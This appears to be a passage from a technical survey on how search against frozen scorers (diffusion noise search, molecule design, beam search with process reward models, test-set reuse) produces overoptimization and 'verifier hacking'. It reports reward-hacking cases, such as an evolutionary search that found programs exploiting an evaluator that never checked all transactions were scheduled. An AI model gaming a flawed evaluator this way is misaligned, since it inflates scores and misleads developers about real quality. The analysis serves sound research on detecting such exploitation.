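*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced feedback to reduce the exploitation of a scorer. The paper studies diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many passes through a neural network. If the process adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture, so one can improve the picture by using a frozen scorer to search for better noise.

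They compared three algorithms. Random search is best-of-n applied to the starting noise. Zero-order search starts from one random noise sample, tries a few others a fixed distance away, moves to the one whose picture scores highest, and repeats. Search over paths works on unfinished pictures, much as beam search works on unfinished text. It makes several versions of each picture by adding different fresh noise, removes slightly more noise than it added, keeps the highest scorers, and repeats until no noise is left.

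The first tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes such as "volcano" and "Arctic wolf". Image classifiers rated how clearly a picture belonged to its class, and random search chose among up to 256 candidates per picture. As the number of candidates grew, the pictures became easier to recognize, but FID, the standard measure of distance between a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, eventually got worse. Separate measures showed that the pictures were still becoming more realistic but less varied.

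Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking" and attribute it partly to random search, which can pick noise from anywhere and so quickly converges on whatever scores highly. Zero-order search and search over paths make small changes, and both reduced the problem somewhat.

Optimizing against a classifier can produce a monotonous set of pictures even if the classifier rates every picture correctly, because it scores each one independently. This loss of variety is therefore not quite scorer error in the sense used for text.

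The small steps in zero-order search also preserved variety. When Ma and colleagues lengthened them, the pictures became the most recognizable of any step size, but FID started to worsen after about 1,000 passes through the network, or no more than 20 scores at 50 passes per picture. The search used feedback in the same way, so the longer steps must account for the difference. Short steps keep each picture close to its own random starting noise, and those starting points are spread out.

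A second set of tests measured the quality of single pictures. For each of 200 text prompts, every algorithm was allowed 2,880 passes through the image model FLUX.1-dev. That is enough for 96 finished pictures, so random search and zero-order search used about the same number of scores. Search over paths scores partly finished pictures, so it can use a different number of scores for the same amount of computing. A separate language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the chosen pictures out of 100. The average grade without search was 84.3.

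| Scorer guiding the search | Random search: gain on that scorer | Random search: gain in grade | Zero-order: gain on that scorer | Zero-order: gain in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 0.59 | 1.75 | 0.54 | 1.61 |
| CLIPScore (match to prompt) | 0.11 | 1.86 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 0.61 | 2.80 | 0.53 | 1.93 |

Random search gained more on every scorer and also received better grades. With ImageReward, it gained 4.6 grade points for each point on the scorer, compared with 3.6 for zero-order search. On the aesthetic score, the two ratios were equal. Search over paths did about as well as zero-order search. With one picture per prompt, small differences could be chance, but small steps with feedback mostly made the search slower, with no sign that they protected the quality of individual pictures.

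The adaptive search in the linear example was far faster than best-of-n, but it used the exact value of every score and then made one long move. Here, zero-order search compared two neighbors at a time, discarded the scores once it knew the winner, and took short steps through a space with very many dimensions. Ma and colleagues also tried using gradients on ImageNet and found faster progress at first but no significant advantage for the same amount of computation. Since a single gradient reveals everything in the linear example, this suggests that the score is far from linear in the starting noise.

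### Feedback inside a fixed neighborhood

The image experiments test feedback with short steps, feedback with long steps, and independent draws from the whole space. They don't test independent draws from a small neighborhood, which would show what feedback adds when distance is the same. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026), a drug design study, includes this comparison.

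Its program, HELiX, starts from a molecule already known to bind to a target protein. It undoes some of the chemical reactions that would produce the molecule, then rebuilds with other ingredients, so every candidate shares part of its synthesis with the original. HELiX learns from each batch of scores which changes to propose next. A baseline program drew at random from the same set of possible molecules. Both used 10,000 scores from a frozen model that predicts binding to the protein sEH.

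| | Random draws | HELiX |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding improved close relatives | 0.6% | 11% |
| Distinct high-scoring relatives | 166 | 933 |
| Average score of the top ten | 7.97 | 8.22 |
| Best score | 8.12 | 8.31 |

Feedback greatly increased the number of high-scoring molecules but hardly raised the best score. Scores from this model typically run from 0 to 8.5, so the best score had little room to rise. The feedback would therefore mainly help someone who wants a few hundred molecules rather than one. The study reports no independent check of these particular molecules, so it is unclear how much of either increase was scorer error.

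Another test kept feedback roughly constant and varied how far the search went from a known molecule. It compared HELiX with SCENT, a related program that also learns from scores but builds molecules from scratch. The experimenters added random noise to the scores during the search, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points, then graded the results without it. HELiX's top ten barely changed, while SCENT's deteriorated quickly. Staying near a molecule known to work limits how badly a misled search can do. But random noise has no pattern for a search to learn, so this test provides little evidence about the repeatable errors of a frozen scorer.

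### Checking with a second scorer

Drug designers were using second scorers to look for exploitation before Gao's experiment. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) trained three classifiers to predict whether a molecule would be active against a protein. Each was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. They trained the first on half the data and used it to guide the search. They trained the second on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. The predictions of the second and third classifiers, called control scores, were not used in the search.

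Renz's group ran three search algorithms on three proteins. One generated molecules by mutation and crossover, another repeatedly retrained a neural network on its own best output, and the third moved a swarm of points through a numerical map of molecules. As the guiding score rose, the control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. The group concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of one classifier, and suggested stopping each search once the control scores stop rising.

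In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022), Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto reproduced the gap but disputed the explanation. They set aside a tenth of the original molecules, added close variants, and scored them all without running a search. Among the molecules with the highest guiding scores, the guiding score still differed by about 0.3 on average from the control score, which came from the classifier trained on the other half of the data. For one protein, EGFR, the top molecules had guiding scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and control scores below 0.2.

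Any selection by score produces this error, including best-of-n. Langevin and colleagues then used the molecules they had set aside to work out which control scores to expect for each guiding score. The molecules generated by the searches did no worse than expected. At equal proxy scores, then, adaptive search showed no more error than plain selection, which agrees with the linear example and roughly with Gao's curves.

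The test could easily have missed a moderate difference, because the three datasets held between 667 and 842 molecules each, of which between 40 and 140 were active. Langevin's group accept that some exploitation remains possible. They also built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed from the outset, and the searches opened no major gap between them. However, these searches began from molecules like the training data, whereas Renz's began from a random selection out of a large database, so part of the improvement may have come from staying closer to the training data.

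Agreement between such classifiers can also be misleading. In one of the new tasks, the control scores stayed close to the guiding score, yet the neural network produced chains of repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long strings with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which are useless as drugs. The classifiers had learned from the same kind of data, so gaps in that data affected them all. Of the two parts of scorer error described earlier, a control score of this sort reveals only the one that changes with retraining.

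A scorer built on other principles might catch more. In the HELiX study, HELiX and the established program REINVENT4 each made 1,000 calls per starting molecule to AutoDock Vina, which estimates how tightly a molecule fits into a protein. GNINA, a neural network that neither search had used, then rescored the top 50 molecules from each. HELiX had the better Vina scores for both starting molecules, and GNINA also scored its molecules higher, 6.29 to 5.91 for one and 6.23 to 5.51 for the other.

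HELiX's lead is therefore not purely a quirk of Vina. But the two scorers ranked the molecules very differently, with a rank correlation below 0.3, so at least one of them must often be wrong. The comparison also ranks two adaptive searches without including the starting molecules or any randomly drawn ones, so it doesn't measure how much of either search's improvement was real.

Laboratory measurements avoid the need to choose a second scorer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, trained a scorer on variants of green fluorescent protein close to the natural sequence, froze it, and used it to search a wider range of sequences. The selected sequences' scores rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

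This is overoptimization against a physical quantity, so it is clear which number to believe. The paper uses it to argue for updating scorers during a search, and it involves no independent sampling. The candidates moved further from the training data as the search received more feedback, so either the feedback or the distance could have caused the overoptimization.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

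An adaptive search can include independent sampling. If a developer starts ten separate runs and keeps the best result, each run adapts to its own scores but not to the others'. Oved, Pony and colleagues (*Evolution or Illusion?*, 2026) measured how much this choice matters in evolutionary search, where a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator scores each version. They ran three search strategies on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 rewrites each, or 8,000 proposals in total. Their evaluators were also fixed, but they were ordinary programs rather than learned scorers.

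The best way to divide a budget of proposals into runs varied widely. With about 800 proposed rewrites on a task that assigns language models to servers, the EvoX strategy did best with 4 runs of 196, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. The division also changed which strategy won. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX came last of three strategies with a single run but first with the best of forty runs. A claim that one search beats another at a given number of queries therefore means little unless it specifies how each search divided its queries.

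Extra runs also uncovered a flaw in one evaluator. The task was to schedule 100 transactions as quickly as possible in each of three workloads, but the evaluator never checked that a program had scheduled all of them. In 2 of 40 runs, a third strategy called AdaEvolve found programs that scheduled only one transaction per workload. The best of these scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386.

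The chance that a set of runs includes at least one of those two is 5% for one run, 15% for three and 76% for twenty. Independent repeat runs exposed the error here, although finding it within a run required feedback. AdaEvolve's best result on this task did not improve after the fortieth rewrite.

The two runs also distort AdaEvolve's average, which was 4,766 per run, the highest of the three strategies. If both faulty programs scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

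### The experiment that is still missing

The studies differ in whether they include independent sampling, whether they match the number of queries and whether they check the results.

| Study | Independent search | Adaptive search | Equal queries? | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning | No | Gold scorer |
| Ma and colleagues, text prompts | Random search | Zero-order search | Yes, about 96 per prompt | Separate language model |
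| Langevin and colleagues | Selection from existing molecules | Three algorithms | No, equal scores instead | Separately trained classifiers |
| *Hit Expansion*, sEH | Random draws nearby | HELiX | Yes, 10,000 | None |
| *Hit Expansion*, docking | None | HELiX and REINVENT4 | Yes, 1,000 | Second docking scorer |
| *Janus*, protein | None | One search | No comparison | Laboratory measurements |
| Oved and colleagues | Best-of-n, for reference only | Three strategies | Yes, up to 8,000 | Inspection of the best programs |

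Only the image study compares both kinds of search at equal numbers of queries and uses a separate judge. Its adaptive search deliberately took small steps, and its judge had no part in training the scorers, so disagreement between judge and scorer could reflect different criteria as well as errors. None of the studies cited here makes this comparison for a reward model that scores text.

Such an experiment could start from Gao's design, with a gold scorer, a frozen proxy trained on its labels, and one starting model. Every search would get the same number of proxy scores per prompt, for instance 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Four searches would separate feedback from distance:

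| | Anywhere the search can reach | Close to one starting response |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Best-of-n | Best of n random edits |
| Feedback | Repeated rewriting, with no limit on change | Repeated small edits within the same limit |

A fifth search would draw all its responses in advance and use their scores to build a new response, as in the majority-vote attack. A control could build a response in the same way, but with the scores shuffled. The shuffled scores would provide no information about the scorer, so any loss of gold score would come from the building method alone.

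The results should include the rise in proxy score and the rise in gold score for every search and budget. If adaptive searches have a larger scorer error than best-of-n at the same proxy score, feedback steers them toward errors. If the errors are equal, feedback only makes the searches reach the same error sooner, and a developer can compensate by stopping earlier. Distance from the starting model is harder to record, because a search that returns one edited text has no obvious distribution from which to compute a KL divergence. The text's probability under the starting model could be used instead.

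To separate random variation in the labels from systematic bias, the experimenters would need to repeat the whole experiment with several proxies, each trained on a fresh set of labels from the gold scorer. They would also need to run each search many times, since a flaw found in only one run out of twenty can largely determine the average.

A comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning would also have to state the number of prompts, because reinforcement learning queries the scorer only during training. With a million scores and 10,000 prompts to answer, best-of-n can use 100 scores per prompt, and reinforcement learning can use the whole million to train one model. With 100,000 prompts, best-of-n can use only 10 scores per prompt, while the trained model needs no additional scores.

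## Search that scores unfinished answers

Best-of-n finishes every mathematical solution it starts, even one that goes wrong in its second line. Step-level beam search tries to avoid this wasted computation by scoring solutions while the language model is still writing them. The model writes several possible first steps, a scorer rates each one, and the search keeps the highest-scoring few. The model then writes several continuations of each one kept, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are finished. A partial solution is called a prefix, and the number of prefixes kept at each step is the beam width. The search is adaptive because the scores determine which prefixes the model continues.

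The scorer is often a process reward model, trained to judge each step of a solution. An outcome value model instead estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct final answer. Both usually stay frozen during the search.

### Ten selections instead of one

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each step the search generates four candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that all candidates are equally good and that the errors in their scores are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The largest of four such errors averages $1.03s$. If a solution's total score is the sum of its step scores, the error in the final solution's total score averages $10.3s$.

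Best-of-n can write four complete solutions with the same 40 steps. The total error of a random solution has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}\,s$, or $3.2s$, so the winner's error averages only $3.3s$. Best-of-n would need about 1,000 complete solutions to reach $10.3s$. The step-by-step search reaches it with 40 steps because four choices at each of ten steps allow about a million combinations.

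The search also gains quality faster than best-of-four, as in the linear example. If the standard deviation at each step is 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for error, the search gains 6.6 points of quality and 3.7 of error, while best-of-four gains 2.1 and 1.2. Error makes up 36% of the total gain in both cases.

The errors don't add up if each score is a fresh estimate of the whole solution's eventual quality. Each step's score then replaces the previous one, so the final score contains only the last selection's error of $1.03s$. The earlier errors still reduce quality because they lead the search to choose worse steps. With the same standard deviations, the search loses 1.6 points of quality over ten steps compared with a perfect scorer.

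When a search compares candidates, any scoring error they share cancels out. If a scorer overrates a solution for its confident opening, it overrates every continuation of that opening by the same amount, so the choice among them doesn't change. But a search that keeps several prefixes also compares these continuations with those of other openings, and the inflated scores can lead it to discard the other openings.

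### A critical width

A wider search has more candidates at each step, so its largest error is larger. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used this growth to predict the width beyond which search does harm. They consider a pool of $n$ candidates in which one is correct and has a true quality $\Delta$ higher than the rest. The scores have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best-scoring wrong candidate benefits from the largest of $n-1$ errors, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, while the correct candidate has a single error that averages zero. The wrong candidate's bonus exceeds $\Delta$ once $n$ exceeds

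$$\hat n = 1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Their version of beam search gives each of $k$ prefixes $k$ continuations, so $n=k^2$ and the critical width is $\sqrt{\hat n}$, rounded down. This width is 1 when $\Delta=\sigma$, 2 when $\Delta=2\sigma$ and 9 when $\Delta=3\sigma$, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

This formula gives roughly the pool size at which the best wrong candidate's expected score overtakes the correct one's. Selection can still beat a random choice in larger pools. With $\Delta=2\sigma$, for example, $\hat n$ is 8.4, but in a pool of ten the correct candidate still wins 67% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice.

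The formula also assumes only one correct candidate, however large the pool. If a tenth of candidates are correct, a pool of 100 contains ten, and large errors can raise their scores too. The chance of selecting a correct candidate then rises to 93%. This agrees with the earlier result that independent Gaussian errors never make true reward fall under best-of-n. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their width is a lower bound on the safe width, but also write that search beyond it degrades performance.

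One study tested beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two scorers were a process reward model and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the language model that generated it. A beam width of 1 means no selection.

| Language model | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 |
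|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.7% | 75.1% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Llama | 59.2% | 65.4% | 59.7% | 54.3% |
| Mistral | 42.3% | 51.2% | 42.4% | 38.5% |

From these results they infer a critical width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model. They read both values off the accuracy curves without measuring $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, so the experiment doesn't test the formula. It also never reached a width at which the process reward model hurt accuracy. Width 4 already took about a week on one processor for each subject and random seed.

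The two declines under perplexity are uncertain, with standard errors of 3.4 and 2.7 points at width 4. If they are real, independent noise can't explain them, since at worst it would make selection no better than chance. A more likely cause is that perplexity systematically favors some wrong answers, for instance because they are fluent.

### One wrong turn is enough

A search that never backtracks cannot recover once it has discarded every prefix that could still lead to the right answer. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, call such prefixes viable. Assuming that each score equals the true value plus a bounded bias and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove a lower bound on the chance that a search of width 1 selects a non-viable prefix.

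Let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before the noise. The search must fail if the noise on every viable candidate is below some level $\lambda$ while the noise on at least one non-viable candidate is above $\Gamma+\lambda$. With $N^*$ viable and $N^-$ non-viable candidates, this happens with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^*}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N^-}\right]$$

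where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. The bound holds for any $\lambda$, so one can use the $\lambda$ that makes it largest.

Suppose that one of four candidates is viable and leads the others by $\sigma$. The bound gives a failure rate of at least 22%, and the actual rate is 45%. Survival chances multiply across steps, so after ten such steps the bound allows at most a 9% chance that the search still has a viable prefix, and the actual chance is 0.3%. Joo and Klabjan describe this as a risk that grows with depth. Under their assumptions, the noise doesn't grow as a solution gets longer, so the growing risk is the chance that the search has made at least one fatal mistake.

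Unguided sampling suffers more from the same problem. A search that chose at random among the four candidates would still have a viable prefix after all ten steps about once in a million tries, so guided search is more than 2,000 times as likely to succeed. The theorem therefore explains why long solutions are hard, but not why guided search would do worse than best-of-n. A wider beam helps, because a search that keeps $w$ prefixes fails only if at least $w$ non-viable candidates outscore every viable one.

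Their remedy, maximin search, targets errors that similar prefixes share. Instead of keeping the prefixes with the highest total score, it keeps the set that maximizes

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}}$$

where the sums run over the prefixes in the set, $s_i$ is a score, and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes, from 0 to 1. $B$ limits how large the shared errors can be. If errors vary smoothly with similarity, this quantity is a lower bound on the set's total true value. For two prefixes, the penalty is $2B$ if they are identical and $1.4B$ if they have nothing in common. A pair of near-duplicates therefore needs a total score about $0.6B$ higher to be worth keeping.

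The experiments used two small language models, four mathematics benchmarks, and budgets of 16 or 64 candidates per step. Across the 16 combinations, maximin search averaged 46.5% accuracy and ordinary beam search averaged 44.4%. Maximin's results ranged from 0.2 points worse than beam search to 7.8 points better. The largest gain was on a benchmark of 30 competition problems that the experimenters ran three times, so it amounts to seven more correct answers out of 90.

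Another test added independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores. Ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while maximin search lost 1.4%. The penalty isn't designed for independent noise, however, so this test provides little evidence about shared errors.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the coverage of beam search and independent sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Beam search generated eight candidates for every prefix it kept.

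With one finished solution on GSM8K, beam search guided by a process reward model led independent sampling by more than 20 points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, independent sampling overtook beam search guided by an outcome value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Beam search fell behind even though it generated about eight times as many steps per finished solution.

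The early advantage was largest on moderately difficult problems. Yu and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work by Snell and colleagues (2024). With the outcome value model, the advantage was 23 points on the second of MATH's five difficulty levels and 7 points on the hardest. At 32 solutions, the search trailed by 3 points on the easiest level and 24 on the hardest.

To find out why searches failed, researchers completed partial solutions several times and counted a partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome value model, the search had valid partial solutions at some step and discarded them all.

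Independent sampling gives better coverage, however. Solutions from one beam search often share their early steps, so 32 of them may repeat the same mistake. Independent samples are more varied, but someone who needs a single answer must still use a scorer to choose among them.

Comparisons of the final answer show a much smaller difference. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy. Beam search, which kept four prefixes and generated more text, averaged about 71.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ordinary beam search also roughly matched best-of-n in Joo and Klabjan's experiments, at 44.4% against 45.0%. It did worse in nine of the 16 combinations and better in five.

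The scorer's training also affects how well a search handles more candidates. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) ran the same beam search with several scorers, keeping four prefixes and trying 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. With 12 continuations, a scorer trained on both step labels and final answers beat one trained on final answers alone by 4.9% on two benchmarks. A scorer trained on pseudo-labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

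Wider search can also do harm when the reward comes from human preferences. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applied beam search to language models trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. The paper showed that searching for the most probable text under such a model amounts to searching for text with a high learned reward. Keeping five beams raised win rates, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15% over ordinary decoding. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and win rates fell, even though GPT-4 is known to rate long answers more highly.

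### When exact scores are not enough

Beam search can fail even if every score is exact. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues prove this in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) for the case where a prefix's score is the average reward of the language model's completions of that prefix. Developers often train scorers on this average because they can estimate it by sampling many completions.

In one example, the answers are random strings of 20 binary digits. A string that starts with 1 earns about 0.002. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The average reward after an initial 0 is about 0.001, half the average after an initial 1. Beam search that ranks prefixes by average reward therefore discards every prefix that starts with 0, and ends with a reward of about 0.002, unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes. Best-of-1,000 finds a string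 worth 1 about 39% of the time.

The scores here are correct, but they describe typical continuations, while the search is meant to find the best ones. A sampler that chooses each digit with probability proportional to the average reward would start with 0 a third of the time, and the later scores would then lead it to a reward of 1.

Such a sampler is exact if the scores are exact, but small errors can build up. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, a language model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the goal is a random string without c. If the scorer is exact except that it overrates any prefix ending in a by 10%, the sampler picks a with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. A string of 10,000 letters then has about 5,240 a's. An exact sampler would write about 5,000, give or take 50, so almost all of this sampler's strings are atypical.

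The errors would cancel if the score of each prefix, $\hat V$, equaled the average score of its continuations. The sampler would then multiply the language model's probability for a string of length $H$ by

$$\frac{\hat V(y_1)}{\hat V(\varnothing)}\times\frac{\hat V(y_1y_2)}{\hat V(y_1)}\times\dots\times\frac{\hat V(y_1\dots y_H)}{\hat V(y_1\dots y_{H-1})}=\frac{\hat V(y_1\dots y_H)}{\hat V(\varnothing)}$$

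where $\varnothing$ is the empty prefix. Every intermediate score appears once above a line and once below, so only the error on the finished string matters. The scorer in the example doesn't meet this condition, because each error disappears as soon as the next letter arrives. Scorers that developers train separately on prefixes of every length have no particular reason to meet it either.

### Backtracking

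Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is a sampler called VGB, which can delete its latest step as well as add a new one. The weight for adding a step is the language model's probability for that step times the score of the resulting longer prefix. The weight for deleting the latest step is the current prefix's score. Half the time the sampler does neither, which the proof requires.

With these weights, the walk crosses each link between two prefixes equally often in both directions over the long run. A finished answer has only one link, to the prefix just before it, and the weight of that link depends on that answer's own score. Errors in the intermediate scores therefore change how long the walk takes but not how often it reaches one finished answer relative to another.

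If every intermediate score is within a constant factor of the true average, the number of moves grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. The walk may stop at an unfinished answer and have to start again, which raises the total to roughly the cube of the length. A variant brings it back to the square. Sampling complete answers and rejecting the bad ones can take exponentially many tries.

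The guarantee requires exact scores for finished answers. A developer with a frozen reward model can supply the exact proxy score but not the true reward. Backtracking would then remove the distortion from scoring prefixes, and VGB would sample correctly from the distribution that the proxy score defines. If the reward model overrates a finished answer, VGB will still produce it too often.

In one experiment, a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB and a sampler without backtracking both had exact checks on finished answers. VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92, and the two were about equally good on two other measures. Across the experiments, VGB's improvements generally required extra computation.

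### Feedback or harder scoring

Unlike best-of-n, beam search uses feedback and relies on scores for unfinished answers. An unfinished answer is harder to score because the scorer has to predict what the language model will write next. Cinquin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between scores near the end of a solution and the correctness of its answer, but only 0.37 for scores ten steps earlier. Part of that drop would occur even with a perfect scorer, because the outcome is still undecided early in a solution.

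Yu and colleagues separated the two more directly. They finished each candidate once and ranked the candidates by the same verifier's score for the finished version, instead of its score for the unfinished one. The search then kept a valid prefix 1.7 to 6 percentage points more often, depending on the problems. The search was still adaptive, so the improvement came from better information about each prefix.

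Monte Carlo tree search, another method Cinquin and colleagues tested, also uses feedback without relying on scores for unfinished answers. It extends a promising prefix to a finished answer, scores that answer, and uses the result to decide which prefix to extend next. With about as many finished answers as best-of-8, it averaged 71.2% accuracy, not significantly different from best-of-8's 72.7%. Feedback alone therefore did not clearly help or hurt accuracy, at least with so few answers.

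None of these experiments compares accuracy at equal proxy scores, so they can't show whether beam search introduces more error than best-of-n for the same rise in score. They do show that a scorer can work well for choosing among finished answers but poorly for choosing among unfinished ones.

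## Why reused test sets have misled less than theory allows

Machine learning researchers have reused the same few test sets for years, choosing each new model after seeing how earlier ones scored. In theory, this could have made the scores almost meaningless. Studies that retested the models on fresh data found that reuse had done little harm, and researchers have proposed several explanations. If those explanations also held for a reward model, developers could reuse one scorer much more freely than the worst case suggests.

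### Old models on fresh data

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. They used the original image sources and followed the original labeling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 points on the ImageNet one, too much for chance to explain.

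Accuracy fell either because the models had adapted to the old images or because the new images were harder. The newest models tended to lose the least, whereas adaptation should have made them lose the most, because their designers had seen the most scores. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

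Small differences in filtering can make images harder to classify. Paid workers filtered ImageNet's pictures by picking out those that showed a given class. Recht and colleagues collected new pictures and found that average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when they matched the original approval rates, but 2.1 points higher when they used the pictures that workers approved most often, although both new sets had correct labels.

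They acknowledge that their test would miss a loss that was the same for every model. It could also miss a small loss that grew with adaptation, because harder images can hide it by spreading the models' scores further apart.

Kaggle competitions avoid this problem because the site normally splits each test set at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found that they usually agreed closely. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, they differed by only about a percentage point, even among the top tenth of submissions.

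The largest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public examples. With yes-or-no labels, a majority-vote attack using that many random guesses would have gained about 12 false points. In a speech recognition competition, Kaggle scored 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public examples, more than seven submissions per example. The top submissions still did slightly better on the private part than on the public part. However, the submissions came from many teams, so no contestant could have combined them all.

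Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its data properly, and the others had very small test sets, including one with 90 public examples and one with data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. They also found signs of mild overfitting, because gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission.

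### When tuning does overfit

Tuning on a small validation set can substantially hurt performance on test data. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalyzed seven collections of experiments that tuned hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They define overtuning as ending with a setting that scores better on validation data than an earlier choice but worse on test data.

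In 38.5% of the runs, tuning never improved test performance by more than 0.001. Of the rest, about 60% had no overtuning, but in about 10% the final setting was worse on test data than the first one tried. Overtuning was worst with little data. In the most closely studied collection, some runs had only 500 examples and used a fifth of them for validation, so the winning setting was chosen using only 100 examples.

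Most of these runs tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, so overtuning doesn't require adaptive search. Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two programs that use earlier results to choose the next setting. The adaptive programs had 9% and 21% higher odds of some overtuning, but when it occurred, it was about a quarter smaller. They also describe a study by Schröder and colleagues (2025), in which adaptive search produced a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search did, but slightly better test scores. This resembles the linear example, where adaptive search gained more of both error and quality.

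### Similar models and many classes

One explanation for the mild results is that researchers mostly submit similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* examined 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

Similarity between models helps because a test set that happens to overstate one model's accuracy will also overstate the accuracy of models that make the same mistakes. Adding up each model's separate chance of a misleading score therefore overestimates the total risk. For 50,000 images and a tolerance of one percentage point, the usual calculation allows 257,397 models chosen in advance, and accounting for similarity allows about four times as many. Similarity also weakens the majority-vote attack, which works only if the classifiers' mistakes largely cancel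 out.

The guarantee for adaptive searches has a stricter condition. Every model the analyst might have tried must agree on at least 98.5% of images with its stand-ins, which come from a much smaller set of models. If this holds, the guarantee can reduce the largest possible error from 29 points to 9 for 100 adaptive queries on 50,000 images. In the same study's automated search over network designs, two randomly chosen designs agreed on 97.5% of images on average. This suggests that some real searches may come close to meeting the condition, but doesn't show that they do.

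More classes also make a test set harder to overfit. A random guess among a thousand classes is right for only about 50 of 50,000 images, and a wrong guess still leaves 999 possible labels. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed by an attacker who knows nothing about the labels grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, as long as the false gain is small. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) closed the gap between their best attacks and this limit.

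Real attackers usually know something about the labels. Feldman and colleagues used an existing ImageNet model to narrow each image to its two most likely classes, which makes the problem nearly binary. Their best attack still gained only about 3 percentage points of false accuracy from 5,000 queries. On the same number of random binary labels, the majority-vote attack would gain about 10.

Overtuning was also more common on tasks with two classes than on tasks with more. But the experiments generally used different performance measures for the two kinds of task, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

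### Analysts who forget

The majority-vote attack gives equal weight to every score it has ever received. Most people don't work this way, and Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, show that the difference can matter. They describe an analyst's knowledge as a list of numbers that each new answer changes. For an analyst with a recency bias, the influence of an old answer shrinks by at least a factor of $\lambda$ per round. A suitable mechanism can then keep the error after $t$ rounds to about

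$$\sqrt{\frac{K d\,\ln t}{n}},\qquad K=\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}}{\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}}$$

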